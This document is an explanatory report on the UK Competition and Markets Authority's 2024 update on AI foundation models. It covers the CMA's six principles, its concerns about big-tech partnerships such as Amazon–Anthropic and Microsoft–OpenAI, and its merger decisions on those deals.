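# The UK Competition and Markets Authority's April 2024 update paper on AI foundation models and big-tech partnerships

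## Why did the CMA review foundation models, and what principles did it adopt?

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is the UK's main competition and consumer protection authority. On 11 April 2024 it published the short *AI Foundation Models Update paper* (2024) on foundation models, the large AI models behind products such as ChatGPT. The CMA warned that a few large technology firms could come to shape the market in their own interests, and it counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving six of them: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The paper updated an initial report, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), published on 18 September 2023. A longer report with the supporting detail, *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024), followed on 16 April 2024.

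Through merger control, the CMA can review deals and block or change those that would substantially lessen competition. In a market investigation, it can examine a whole market and order remedies even if no firm has broken a rule. It also enforces competition law against cartels and abuses of market power, and consumer law against firms that treat their customers unfairly. When the review began, Parliament was still considering the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill, which would let the CMA set conduct rules for a firm with "strategic market status" in a digital activity. The CMA would also be able to enforce consumer law directly, with penalties of up to 10% of a firm's worldwide turnover.

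### From chip to chatbot

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on a vast amount of data and can be adapted to many tasks. Training breaks the data into small pieces called tokens (for text, words or parts of words), and the model learns how each token relates to the others. In the CMA's example, "I swam across the river to get to the other bank", the words "swam" and "river" show that "bank" has nothing to do with money. The model stores what it learns in its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts step by step, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has. After this pre-training, a developer may fine-tune the model on a smaller, specialised dataset, for instance to answer customers' questions.

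The value chain is the series of steps from raw inputs to finished product, and My AI, the chatbot inside the Snapchat app, depends on all of them. Nvidia is the main supplier of AI accelerator chips, the specialised processors that developers use to train and run models. Cloud providers such as Microsoft fill data centres with such chips and rent out the computing power, or compute. OpenAI uses compute from Microsoft to build the GPT models behind ChatGPT, under an agreement that also brought OpenAI billions of dollars of investment. Snapchat puts OpenAI's technology into its app.

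Some firms do nearly all of this themselves. Google has designed its own accelerator chips, runs its own cloud, trained the PaLM 2 model and put it into its own chatbot, Bard, later renamed Gemini. The CMA calls this vertical integration, meaning that one firm works at several levels of the chain. Most developers lack the computing infrastructure for pre-training and depend on agreements with cloud providers. The biggest cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also develop models, so a developer's supplier is often its rival. Much of the CMA's later concern stems from this.

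### Why the CMA stepped in early

The CMA launched its review on 4 May 2023 and presented it partly as a response to a UK government white paper on AI regulation. The white paper, published that March, had asked existing regulators to apply five general principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, in their own fields. The CMA was also concerned about competition. In the foreword to *AI Foundation Models* (2023), its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, and chair, Marcus Bokkerink, recalled that the arrival of the internet and the smartphone had brought a burst of new companies. They warned that such a period can end in concentrated market power and unhappy consumers if nobody secures the conditions for competition, and they wanted principles in place before that happened again.

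The CMA limited its review to three themes: competition among developers, the effect of the models on other markets such as search, and consumer protection. It left out artificial general intelligence, jobs, copyright, data protection and any detailed study of chip supply. By 2024, however, developers were telling the CMA that a shortage of accelerator chips limited what they could do, and the CMA was planning a separate paper on the subject.

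### The initial report and its open questions

The CMA heard from over 70 developers, business users, consumer groups and academics before it published its initial report and a short version, both titled *AI Foundation Models* (2023). The tone was fairly relaxed. The CMA put the number of foundation models at around 160 and saw signs of vibrant competition in their development. The law firm Cooley observed in *UK Antitrust Regulator Outlines Guiding Principles for AI Foundation Model Market* (2023) that the CMA had named no current competition concerns. For each level of the chain, the CMA described a good outcome and a bad one, and listed the uncertainties that would determine the result.

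One of these was data. Meta had pre-trained Llama 2 entirely on public data, and Stability AI had done the same with its image generator, Stable Diffusion, so a newcomer could too. But public data might run out, and a firm with its own data, such as from a social network, would then have an advantage that others could match only by paying for data. Synthetic data generated by other models seemed a doubtful substitute, because the CMA had heard that training on it can irreversibly degrade a model.

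Computing power raised a similar problem. Larger models had so far performed better than smaller ones, but they cost far more. The CMA cited estimates that computing cost $4 million for Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA and $100 million for the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG. If larger models kept their advantage, perhaps only rich firms and those with a cloud partner could stay at the frontier, but the field would stay open if smaller models proved good enough for most uses. It was also unclear whether early leaders would stay ahead. Feedback from millions of users might help them, though some respondents said that a model's performance is essentially fixed once training ends.

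Competition also depended heavily on open-source models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for others to build on. A university team had built a model called Alpaca from LLaMA for $600, which shows how far open-source models can lower the cost of entry. But the firms behind such models might stop releasing them once they needed to earn money.

Further down the supply chain, the CMA was unsure whether businesses could switch easily between models, whether customers would simply prefer whatever came built into the software they already had, and whether a firm active at several levels would gain by shutting out rivals at one of them. It thought the technology could either weaken or strengthen existing market positions. ChatGPT might challenge Google in search, for example, while an assistant built into a leading word processor might strengthen that product's position. For consumers,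 the main doubts were whether models would "hallucinate" (produce convincing falsehoods) less, and who would be accountable for the falsehoods that remained.

Most of these are questions about technology or demand that no regulator could have settled in 2023. This partly explains why the CMA proposed principles rather than rules. The seven principles were access, diversity, choice, flexibility, fair dealing, transparency and accountability. Cooley linked access and diversity to the development of models; choice, flexibility and fair dealing to their use in other markets; transparency to consumers; and accountability to all three. The CMA called the list unfinished and asked for comments.

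### What respondents asked for

Over the following months the CMA met more than 30 stakeholders to discuss the initial report, held a workshop for 45 people from universities and civil society, and consulted developers and others in the United States. In 2024 it went back to about 20 stakeholders for a final round. The CMA reported strong support for using principles, and almost everyone thought the seven covered the right issues. The principles were not binding, which may help explain the support. The CMA attributed most comments only to "one stakeholder" or "some stakeholders", which makes it hard to tell a disinterested view from a commercial one.

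People wanted more precision. Some asked which principles applied at which level of the chain, and how the principles would relate to the powers in the Bill. Others found the terms vague. They pointed out that "open" and "closed" are the ends of a spectrum, and some doubted that "interoperability", the ability of systems to work together, was feasible between models with different architectures and training data. Some also feared that the largest firms would write any technical standards that emerged.

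There was little evidence on switching, since most respondents had never changed provider. Some feared exclusive contracts or technical lock-in, while one thought the cost was manageable and similar to that of changing any other hardware or software. Respondents' interests differed most on accountability. Deployers, the firms that build models into their own products, need to know how a developer trained a model and what risks it found. Developers were more willing to share some of this information than the rest, for competitive reasons, and one thought deployers were responsible for understanding the risks of their own uses.

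### From seven principles to six

In April 2024 the CMA confirmed six principles. The 2023 wording below follows the CMA's press release, *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*, with a detail on access from the law firm Clifford Chance's *AI foundation models* (2024). The 2024 wording follows the CMA's own explanations and two other law firms' summaries, Cleary Gottlieb's *CMA Publishes Update on Its Initial Review Into AI Foundation Models* and Osborne Clarke's *UK competition regulator updates on AI foundation models*.

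| Principle | Proposed, September 2023 | Final, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Ready access to key inputs without unnecessary restrictions; strong competition despite "powerful partnerships and integrated firms" | Ready access to data, compute, expertise and capital without undue restrictions; partnerships and integrated firms do not weaken others' ability to compete |
| Diversity | A lasting diversity of business models, both open and closed | A lasting diversity of business models and of model types |
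| Choice | Enough choice for businesses to decide how to use models | Enough choice for businesses and consumers to decide how to use models, and to switch without lock-in |
| Flexibility | Freedom to switch models, or use several, according to need | Now part of choice |
| Fair dealing | No anti-competitive conduct, such as self-preferencing, tying or bundling | The same, and no use of vertical integration or partnerships to insulate a firm from competition |
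| Transparency | Information for consumers and businesses on the risks and limits of generated content | The right information on the risks and limits of models, and clarity about when a service uses one |
| Accountability | Developers and deployers answer for the outputs consumers receive | Developers and deployers answer for outputs and for what they control in the chain; developers give deployers the information they need |

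The CMA dropped flexibility as a separate principle and merged it with choice, because it decided that both served the same aim of freedom in how to develop, release and deploy models. Accountability had been on the list from the start, although the law firm Mills & Reeve described it as the replacement for flexibility.

Cleary Gottlieb rightly read the April 2024 revision as stressing the CMA's concern with powerful partnerships, though the 2023 access principle already contained that phrase, as Clifford Chance had reported in February 2024. The revision extended the concern to the diversity and choice principles. It also added partnerships to the fair dealing principle, which covers practices such as self-preferencing (favouring one's own products on a platform one controls) and tying (making customers take one product to get another). The CMA recorded that no respondent thought fair dealing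 needed revision, so the addition seems to have come from what the CMA was seeing in the market.

The new wording on diversity had stronger evidence behind it. Respondents described a growing range of models, some small enough to run on a laptop. A business that needs only a modest model should not have to pay for a frontier one. The old wording, "open and closed", also made open-source models seem more reassuring than they were. Many of the most capable ones came from Meta, Google and other well-funded firms, and Mistral, a French developer that had begun with open releases, had put its newest models under paid licences.

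The CMA changed its accountability principle because deployers cannot warn their customers about risks they do not know of. A business that reaches a model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, may control the data it adds, but only the developer knows what went into pre-training. Under the revised principle, the developer tells the deployer enough to judge the model, and the deployer passes on what users need to make informed decisions. Deployers remain accountable too. In the update paper, the CMA objected to businesses that disclaim responsibility for the AI tools on their own websites, and cited an airline found liable for its chatbot's bad advice.

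### What force the principles have

The CMA urged firms to align their practices with the principles, which have no legal force of their own. From the beginning, it placed them alongside competition and consumer law, which binds firms whether or not they follow the principles.

The principles were meant to give firms advance notice. In the technical report, the CMA followed each principle with a statement of what would worry it. Under access, for example, it would worry about a firm that controls a critical input and withholds it to shield itself from competition. Firms can therefore see what is likely to draw an investigation and change course without one. The CMA had announced in 2023 that the principles would guide its use of the powers in the Bill. In an April 2024 statement that Osborne Clarke quoted, it committed to applying them and to using "all legal powers at our disposal".

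Those powers make some principles easier to enforce than others. Competition law already largely requires fair dealing from dominant firms, and consumer law overlaps with transparency and accountability. Access and diversity have much less legal support. A cloud provider without a dominant position can generally choose its customers, and no competition rule obliges a developer to keep publishing open models, although the CMA would like the market to sustain them. To enforce either principle against an unwilling firm, the CMA would need a merger it could review, the findings of a market investigation, or the new Act.

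The principles did not fully answer the request for precision either. Open Loop UK's *Competition in AI Foundation Models and the CMA AI Principles* (2025), from a programme that Meta supports, found that industry still needed the CMA to clarify its concerns about partnerships, mergers and acquisitions. Meta is one of the six firms and has an interest in that finding, but respondents had told the CMA something similar a year earlier.

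## What did the April 2024 paper warn of, and on what evidence?

In September 2023 the CMA had described good and bad outcomes without deciding which were more likely. By April 2024 it thought the sector was developing in ways that risked the bad ones. Sarah Cardell, its chief executive, announced this change of view at a conference in Washington on the day the update paper came out. She said the CMA had started the work out of curiosity and now had "real concerns". She wanted to apply "the lessons of history" from earlier digital markets, which had also been the theme of the 2023 foreword.

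Much of what had happened in between looks like healthy competition. Developers had released over 120 new models in about six months, bringing the known total above 330. GPT-4 was still widely regarded as a leading model, but Google and Anthropic claimed that their models matched or beat it on several benchmarks. Small models were improving too. Microsoft claimed that its Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, outperformed a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on some tests of coding and common sense. Intel, AMD and the big cloud providers had launched or announced chips to compete with Nvidia's.

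The CMA was worried about who controlled what AI developers needed. Accelerator chips were still scarce, which made developers' dependence on the cloud providers more worrying. According to press reports, OpenAI was offering Google's researchers up to $10 million a year, and Microsoft had just hired the chief executive and other staff of a smaller developer, Inflection AI. Microsoft had also built its Copilot assistant, which runs partly on OpenAI's models, into Office, Windows and the Bing search engine, while Google was adding its own model to search. The CMA's change of tone came from this view of the market's structure, and the update paper gave no example of a large firm actually cutting a rival off.

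### Ability and incentive

The CMA's central argument was that firms with strong positions at both ends of the AI value chain could have the ability and the incentive to protect their existing power and extend it into new markets, reducing choice and quality and raising prices. Some of the six firms are strong in inputs such as compute and data, and some control the routes by which models reach users, such as phones, search engines and office software. A firm with both can use its strength at one end to gain an advantage at the other. It also has a motive to do so, because AI may threaten its existing business, as ChatGPT might threaten Google's in search.

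This is a sound way to set out the problem, but the CMA did not examine the incentive closely enough. A cloud provider that turns a developer away loses a customer who might spend billions. It gains only if protecting its own products is worth more than the lost sales, and the CMA estimated neither figure. When a competition authority reviews a merger on this kind of theory, it normally also asks whether the conduct would significantly harm competition. The CMA wrote mostly about what firms "could" do, which is reasonable for an early warning but falls well short of a finding.

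The argument also fits some of the six firms better than others. Google and Microsoft have large cloud businesses, models of their own and products that AI might displace. Nvidia leads in chips but has no search engine or office suite to defend. A threat to one large firm is also an opportunity for another. Microsoft was a distant second in search, so it risked little by putting OpenAI's technology into Bing and stood to gain a lot. The CMA allowed for this when it asked for "sharp-edged competition" between the largest firms as well as from newcomers.

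### Three ways to distort the market

The CMA drew three connected risks from this argument. One was that firms would restrict access to critical inputs. A firm that controls compute, data or expertise could withhold it to stop others from building models that rival its own or its partner's. It could also withhold it to protect a neighbouring market, since a start-up with a new kind of search engine or word processor needs a capable model to build on. Training costs had also risen well beyond the figures in the initial report, which increased developers' need for a rich partner. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the models of the day cost close to $1 billion to train, and he expected the cost to reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

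The CMA also feared that firms would use their existing products to steer users' choice of AI. A firm can preinstall its assistant, bundle it with other software, or make it work more smoothly with that software than a rival's does. Microsoft's inclusion of Copilot in Office and Windows could have this effect. Exclusive access to a leading model could similarly steer businesses that build on models. In 2024, Microsoft's cloud was the only platform other than OpenAI's own that offered OpenAI's models. The CMA described a possible feedback loop in which privileged access to a model strengthens a firm's product, the product generates more data, and the data helps to improve the next model. It accepted that integration also brings innovation and efficiency, so it is hard to tell a useful feature from an obstacle to switching.

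The remaining risk was that partnerships would reinforce or extend market power. A large firm that supplies scarce chips or a route to customers has leverage when negotiating with a developer. It might use an investment to "quash competitive threats", even those that were still uncertain. The CMA added that some deals fell outside merger control and that firms may have structured some of them to avoid it.

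All three risks would be worse in markets with "winner-takes-all" dynamics. If a service improves with each additional user, or with the data those users provide, the leader can extend its lead until one or a few providers dominate the market. Better products then struggle to enter. Some of the markets where firms were deploying the models already had these features, though the CMA did not expect such dynamics everywhere.

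The CMA accepted that partnerships are a normal way to fund technology companies and may be "an essential ingredient for the success of independent developers", so it wanted to judge each on its own facts. This complicates the warning, because the same deal can give a developer the means to compete with Google while leaving it dependent on Amazon.

The paper briefly warned that firms could use AI for familiar abuses of consumers, such as fake reviews, hidden advertising and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, and could mislead people unintentionally when a model hallucinates. Consumers may not know when to be wary. The CMA cited official survey research in which only 17% of adults said they could often recognise when they were using AI.

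### What a count of 90 partnerships can show

The most quoted evidence for the warning was the "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships. Five days later, the CMA explained in the technical report how it had counted them. It had searched public sources for deals made since 2019 between the named firms and companies that develop models, build them into products, or supply data or software tools. It counted investments, with or without a shareholding, and any relationship that either company had called a "partnership" or "collaboration". Most of the deals did not involve a stake of 50% or more, and none of the relationships on the CMA's diagrams was an outright acquisition.

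This broad definition covers very different deals. The examples include Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI in 2023, its $16 million investment in Mistral, Google's purchase of access to Reddit's data, Amazon's offer of Cohere's models on its cloud, and a start-up programme that Meta ran with two other companies. Some deals are between two of the six firms, such as Microsoft's agreement to distribute Meta's Llama 2. Apple is one of the six but does not appear on the diagrams. The CMA knew of Apple's investments in AI but could not confirm that they concerned foundation models.

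The count shows how widely the named firms had spread their ties, and how often several of them backed the same company. Google and Nvidia had both invested in Runway, which makes video models, and Microsoft and Nvidia in Inflection. It cannot show how much influence any of these deals gave, because a minor marketing agreement counts as much as the OpenAI investment. The CMA also did not give the number of deals that developers made with other firms, so 90 could be a large or modest share of the market's partnerships. Shared backing may reduce competition between the investors, or it may protect a developer from depending on one of them. The count justified a closer look at individual deals.

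### The warning factors applied to Amazon and Anthropic

For that closer look the CMA listed four features that would increase its concern about a partnership:

- either party has power over an input critical to developing models;
- the models are highly capable and have significant potential;
- either party has power in markets where firms use, or could use, the models;
- either party gains influence over the other's development or deployment of models, particularly where they exchange information and their incentives may align.

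Amazon's partnership with Anthropic is a useful test of the paper's warning. Amazon completed a $4 billion investment in March 2024 and announced another $4 billion that November. The concern about inputs is clear because Amazon is one of the three largest cloud providers, designs its own AI chips and supplied Anthropic with compute. But Anthropic had a similar agreement with Google, which made it harder for Amazon to put pressure on Anthropic. Anthropic's capability is the easiest factor to judge, since it had released Claude 3 in March 2024 and claimed that the model outperformed GPT-4.

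Amazon's power over the use of models was less clear. It sold access to Claude through Bedrock, its marketplace for models, and could also reach users through its shopping site and Alexa. The CMA thought model marketplaces were at an early stage but might one day become a means of control. The case was stronger for Microsoft, which had Office and Windows.

Influence is the hardest factor to judge from outside, because it depends on confidential terms. The best evidence comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which in January 2024 used its legal powers to demand documents about the partnerships between Amazon and Anthropic, Google and Anthropic, and Microsoft and OpenAI. FTC staff found in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) that the cloud companies had acquired significant equity, rights to a share of revenue and, to varying degrees, rights of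 consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the money they received on the investor's cloud, which the staff called "circular spending". Some terms let the partners place engineers in each other's companies, or gave the cloud company data on a model's performance and finances.

The cloud companies valued this information. One called it a "multi-year crystal ball" into what AI infrastructure would need, according to the FTC staff's summary. According to another document, a partnership would let the company learn to refine such models sooner than if it waited for its own to mature. The staff removed names to protect trade secrets, so readers cannot tell which of these passages, if any, came from Amazon.

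On the public evidence of 2024, the partnership between Amazon and Anthropic clearly met the factors on inputs and capability, partly met the one on downstream power, and may well have met the one on influence. The CMA set no thresholds or weights for the factors. Almost any deal between a large cloud provider and a leading developer would meet the first two, so in practice the degree of influence has to distinguish a worrying partnership from an ordinary supply contract.

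### The risks in the market of 2025 and 2026

American officials drew different conclusions from the FTC study. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, thought it showed how such partnerships can lock developers in, deprive start-ups of inputs and expose sensitive information. Ferguson voted to publish the report, but in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) he objected to its section on possible effects, which he told readers to skip or to treat with "tremendous skepticism". The staff had looked at only three partnerships in under a year, and had said themselves that this was not a full analysis of competition. Ferguson thought AI might be the most serious challenge the large technology firms had faced since becoming dominant. But he shared the CMA's basic worry, and wanted the FTC to make sure that those firms did not take control of AI companies to blunt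 the threat. He became chair days later, when Donald Trump took office. That August, Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), a law firm's commentary, still described the report's significance as uncertain.

Ferguson's view of the challenge now has considerable support from how the market has developed. No single firm has come to dominate the market for frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic now match or lead Google in model capability, and neither has become a division of a larger firm. By June 2026, investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion (Fortune, 2026).

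But both companies rely on the named firms for compute on a scale that nobody was discussing in 2024. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) set out the minimum sums that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. A later filing raised two of the three sums, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic新增微软、谷歌云计算合同承诺逾100亿美元* (2026). Anthropic has now committed to pay $121.6 billion to Google and $49.2 billion to Microsoft, both by 2033, and $110 billion to Amazon by 2036. It spent about 58 cents of every dollar of revenue on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

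These contracts are evidence against the fear that large firms would withhold compute, at least from the leading developers. Three companies that compete directly with Anthropic in AI models are selling it as much compute as they can. Anthropic also buys from others. In a funding announcement published by its investor GIC, it listed an agreement with SpaceX for chips in the Colossus data centres. Amazon also depends on Anthropic. Sean calculated that Anthropic's minimum payments equal about 19% of the work that Amazon's cloud business has under contract, so Amazon would suffer if Anthropic failed. The contracts do limit Anthropic's freedom to leave. If it found a cheaper supplier in 2028, it would still owe the three cloud providers their minimum payments. FTC staff had described this kind of switching cost in 2025, when the sums were far smaller.

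OpenAI has bought computing power from a wider range of suppliers since 2024. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), from AIStockWire, an investor site that tracks compute contracts, put OpenAI's signed contracts at $730.4 billion, including some stated as "up to" a maximum. Microsoft's share was $250 billion, and Oracle, which is not one of the six firms the CMA named, had about $300 billion. Nvidia has become an investor in OpenAI as well as a supplier, although Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) describes a much smaller stake than the two companies first planned.

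Investment has not brought formal control of Anthropic either. Amazon had put in $18 billion by October 2026, more than twice the figure in the FTC report. After Anthropic's stock market listing, Amazon was due to hold 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, in shares that generally carry no votes (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, expected the founders to go on running the company indefinitely (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). But investors can have influence without votes. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Part-ownership also gives Amazon and Google slightly less reason to compete with Anthropic, whose models rival their own. Together they would hold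 over a quarter of the economic interest in the company, so they would recover part of any sale they lost to it.

There is less evidence on routes to customers. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Those marketplaces belong to Anthropic's competitors, but Claude is on all three of the largest clouds, which gives Anthropic some protection if one of them starts to favour its own models. This doesn't establish whether people who use Windows or Google Search simply accept the assistant they find there, which was the CMA's main example.

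The CMA's concern about inputs applies most to developers without a rich partner, and its warning looks stronger for them. OpenAI and Anthropic hold about 89% of the value of all signed compute contracts, by AIStockWire's count. This doesn't prove that any developer has gone without compute, because the count leaves out what Google and others build for themselves, and a small developer may not need a giant contract. But smaller developers could run short even if no cloud provider set out to exclude them. FTC staff quoted a document in which an employee of one cloud company complained that a few large customers, on steep discounts, were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips and that this was "driving hoarding behavior".

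## Could merger law reach the partnerships?

Merger control was the CMA's most direct way to act on its concern about partnerships. It also lets the CMA demand confidential contracts and internal documents. The CMA examined five AI deals under these rules between December 2023 and March 2025. It cleared one and decided that the other four were not legally mergers.

### The legal test

Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can judge a deal's effect on competition only if the deal has created a "relevant merger situation". This requires two businesses to have "ceased to be distinct", which happens when one gains enough control over the other. The lowest of the three levels of control is material influence, the ability to sway a company's strategy and market behaviour. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine that strategy and behaviour in practice without a controlling shareholding.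 The highest is a controlling interest. A move to a higher level can count as a new merger.

The deal must also be large enough in the UK. In 2024, either the target needed UK turnover above £70 million, or the two businesses together had to supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK, with the deal adding to that share. Once a deal is complete and its material facts are known, the CMA must also make any referral for an in-depth investigation within four months, with some extensions. The CMA considers whether a deal may substantially lessen competition only if the deal meets all these conditions.

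The UK test is broader than most because it requires only "material influence", which is easier to show than the "decisive influence" that many other countries require. A stake of 25% or more generally gives material influence, according to the law firm Willkie, and a smaller stake can do so when combined with something like a board seat.

| Deal | Decision | Question that decided it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
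| Microsoft/Mistral | 17 May 2024 | Did Microsoft have material influence? | No, so not a merger |
| Microsoft/Inflection | 4 September 2024 | Would the deal substantially lessen competition? | A merger, but cleared |
| Amazon/Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Did the deal meet the turnover or share of supply test? | No, so not a merger |
| Alphabet/Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | Did Google have material influence? | No, so not a merger |
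| Microsoft/OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Had Microsoft moved from material influence to de facto control? | No, so no new merger |

### Mistral and Anthropic

Microsoft had put €15 million into Mistral bonds that would convert into less than 1% of the shares, with no board seat and no veto. The CMA reasoned in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) that an agreement to supply compute or distribute a developer's models could also give a cloud provider material influence, if it made the developer dependent on that provider. An exclusive contract might do this, or one that restricted how the developer could sell its technology. Mistral was not in that position, because it had contracted for most of its compute elsewhere and Amazon's cloud also offered its models.

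The news service MLex, in *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers*, was surprised that the CMA had thought hard about such a small deal, and called the CMA's test of material influence very broad. There is a good reason for that breadth, though, because a cloud provider's power over a developer may come almost entirely from the supply contract, and a test limited to votes and board seats would miss it.

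Amazon's partnership with Anthropic was far larger. CCIA (2024), a technology industry association, argued that it was still not a merger, because Amazon had taken a minority stake without exclusivity and Anthropic remained a separate company. The CMA never ruled on that argument. Amazon had gained the right to be consulted on significant business issues, and the CMA thought such rights could in principle contribute to material influence. But according to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million. The CMA also tried various descriptions of what both companies sold, but none gave them a 25% share.

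The share of supply test suits mergers between rivals, because both businesses must supply (or buy) the same kind of thing. Amazon's strength was in cloud computing, where Anthropic was a customer. Macfarlanes' *Refining the UK competition regime*, a law firm's commentary, lists a third, "hybrid" test, which took effect in January 2025. It covers deals in which one business has UK turnover above £350 million and at least a 33% share of some UK supply, while the other need only have a link to the UK. Amazon might well qualify through its cloud business. Whether the CMA could review the same deal today might therefore depend on whether Amazon gained material influence over Anthropic, which the CMA left undecided.

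The CMA did answer that question for Google in *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). It found that Google held only non-voting shares and could not appoint directors. Google did have consultation rights under a side letter first signed in October 2022, but other investors had the same or similar rights. The CMA learned of Google's rights only in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon. Anthropic appeared to have arranged its supplies to avoid depending on one company. Internal documents showed frequent contact with Google, mostly about technical matters, and no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests.

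So the presence of Amazon and others helped show that Google did not have material influence. This reasoning is persuasive on whether Google alone could steer Anthropic, but less reassuring about the web of ties the CMA described in April 2024. Google and Amazon both supply Anthropic and compete with it, so on some matters they may want the same thing from it. Each review looked at one partner's influence, and neither assessed the two partnerships' combined effect on competition.

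### Inflection: when hiring is a merger

Of the five deals, the CMA found only Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff to be a new merger, even though Microsoft did not buy the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost the whole team, including two co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. It also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property and for a promise by Inflection and its shareholders not to sue over the hiring. Inflection kept its chatbot, Pi, and carried on with new employees.

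The CMA had to decide whether Microsoft had acquired an "enterprise", which the Act defines as "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business". Buying "bare assets" does not count. In a 2015 case about the ferry company SeaFrance, the Supreme Court's test was whether the buyer got more than it could have got by hiring people and buying equipment separately in the market.

Microsoft argued that it had only hired people. They had resigned and accepted its offers individually, some of their colleagues had stayed or gone elsewhere, and the offers did not depend on a minimum number accepting. It said the licence was meant to let the recruits use what they knew without the risk of a lawsuit, and that Inflection still owned its products and could do as it liked with them.

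In *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the CMA looked beyond the form of the contracts. The recruits arrived as a working team, with projects, priorities and shared know-how, and could continue Inflection's plans for consumer AI inside Microsoft. The promise not to sue was a condition of the job offers, which makes the hiring look like one planned transaction. Inflection also needed its former staff to help their replacements. The CMA added that a team with the right know-how might count as an enterprise even without a licence, because a model soon becomes obsolete if nobody is developing it.

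Inflection's turnover was too low to meet the turnover test, so the CMA used the share of supply test, based on UK web visits to 14 chatbots in February 2024. ChatGPT had between 60% and 70% of visits, while Microsoft's Copilot and Inflection's Pi had no more than 5% each. Copilot and Pi together had at most 10%, so the deal passed the 25% threshold only because the CMA counted ChatGPT's share as part of Microsoft's, on the ground that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. Pi's share was the increment, which the CMA published as a range of 0–5%.

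This is the most strained part of the decision. Pi's users had stayed with Inflection, and Microsoft objected that the people it hired brought no market share with them. The CMA answered that visits to Pi just before the deal were the best available measure of the business that had moved. The Act gives the CMA wide discretion over such measures, but it is odd to add a share that stayed with the seller to the buyer's total.

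The evidence on harm was much clearer. Pi ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots, and its share was flat while many rivals were growing. Its selling point was emotional intelligence, which competing developers did not see as a serious threat and could copy if customers came to value it. Inflection had barely begun its plan to sell models to businesses, and no potential customer named a feature that made its offer more attractive than those of established suppliers. Joel Bamford, the CMA's executive director for mergers, told the press that Inflection was "not a strong competitor" to Copilot or ChatGPT, as ITPro's *Microsoft swerves anti-trust probe over Inflection AI 'arrangements'* reported. The CMA examined only whether losing Inflection as a rival had harmed competition, and did not test the wider concern in the update paper about access to scarce expertise.

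### OpenAI: influence, but not control

The CMA opened its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI on 8 December 2023, less than three weeks after OpenAI fired and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. It announced its decision on 5 March 2025 and published the full text on 15 April.

Microsoft acknowledged during the inquiry that it had held material influence over OpenAI since its first investment, of $1 billion, in 2019. By the time of the inquiry, the CMA was years too late to review that investment. It had not investigated in 2019 because the sector was young and OpenAI was selling nothing in the UK, according to a footnote in the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). In February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note about a new agreement with OpenAI, which included a further $10 billion. The CMA again decided not to investigate, because it thought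 Microsoft's influence had not changed. The only remaining question was whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control, meaning that it could determine OpenAI's commercial policy rather than just influence it. The CMA accepted that there is no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control.

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, having put in over $13 billion, but had few formal rights. It could not appoint a director, and it had given up a non-voting observer's seat in July 2024 after about seven months. Even so, the CMA found cases in which Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy. OpenAI became less dependent on Microsoft's money in October 2024, when it raised $6.6 billion from Microsoft and others, including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia.

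Compute gave Microsoft more leverage, because Microsoft had been OpenAI's only supplier for years while OpenAI's needs grew rapidly. The CMA concluded that this let Microsoft put significant pressure on OpenAI, and that Microsoft's conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with companies that used other clouds. In January 2025 the companies loosened the arrangement. Microsoft kept a right of first refusal over new capacity, and OpenAI could get elsewhere what Microsoft did not supply. OpenAI could also build capacity with others, mainly for research and training, which allowed it to pursue the Stargate data-centre project with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. Microsoft remained the sole supplier of compute for OpenAI's API.

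Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, apart from OpenAI's own rights and some exceptions, such as technology relating to artificial general intelligence. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a software company that competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI did make a deal with Apple, and according to Microsoft, OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise product directly targeted Microsoft's customers. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control, but in September 2024 it described Microsoft's position over five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used these potential levers. The CMA removed most of the detail from the published decision for commercial confidentiality, so outsiders cannot judge how close the decision was.

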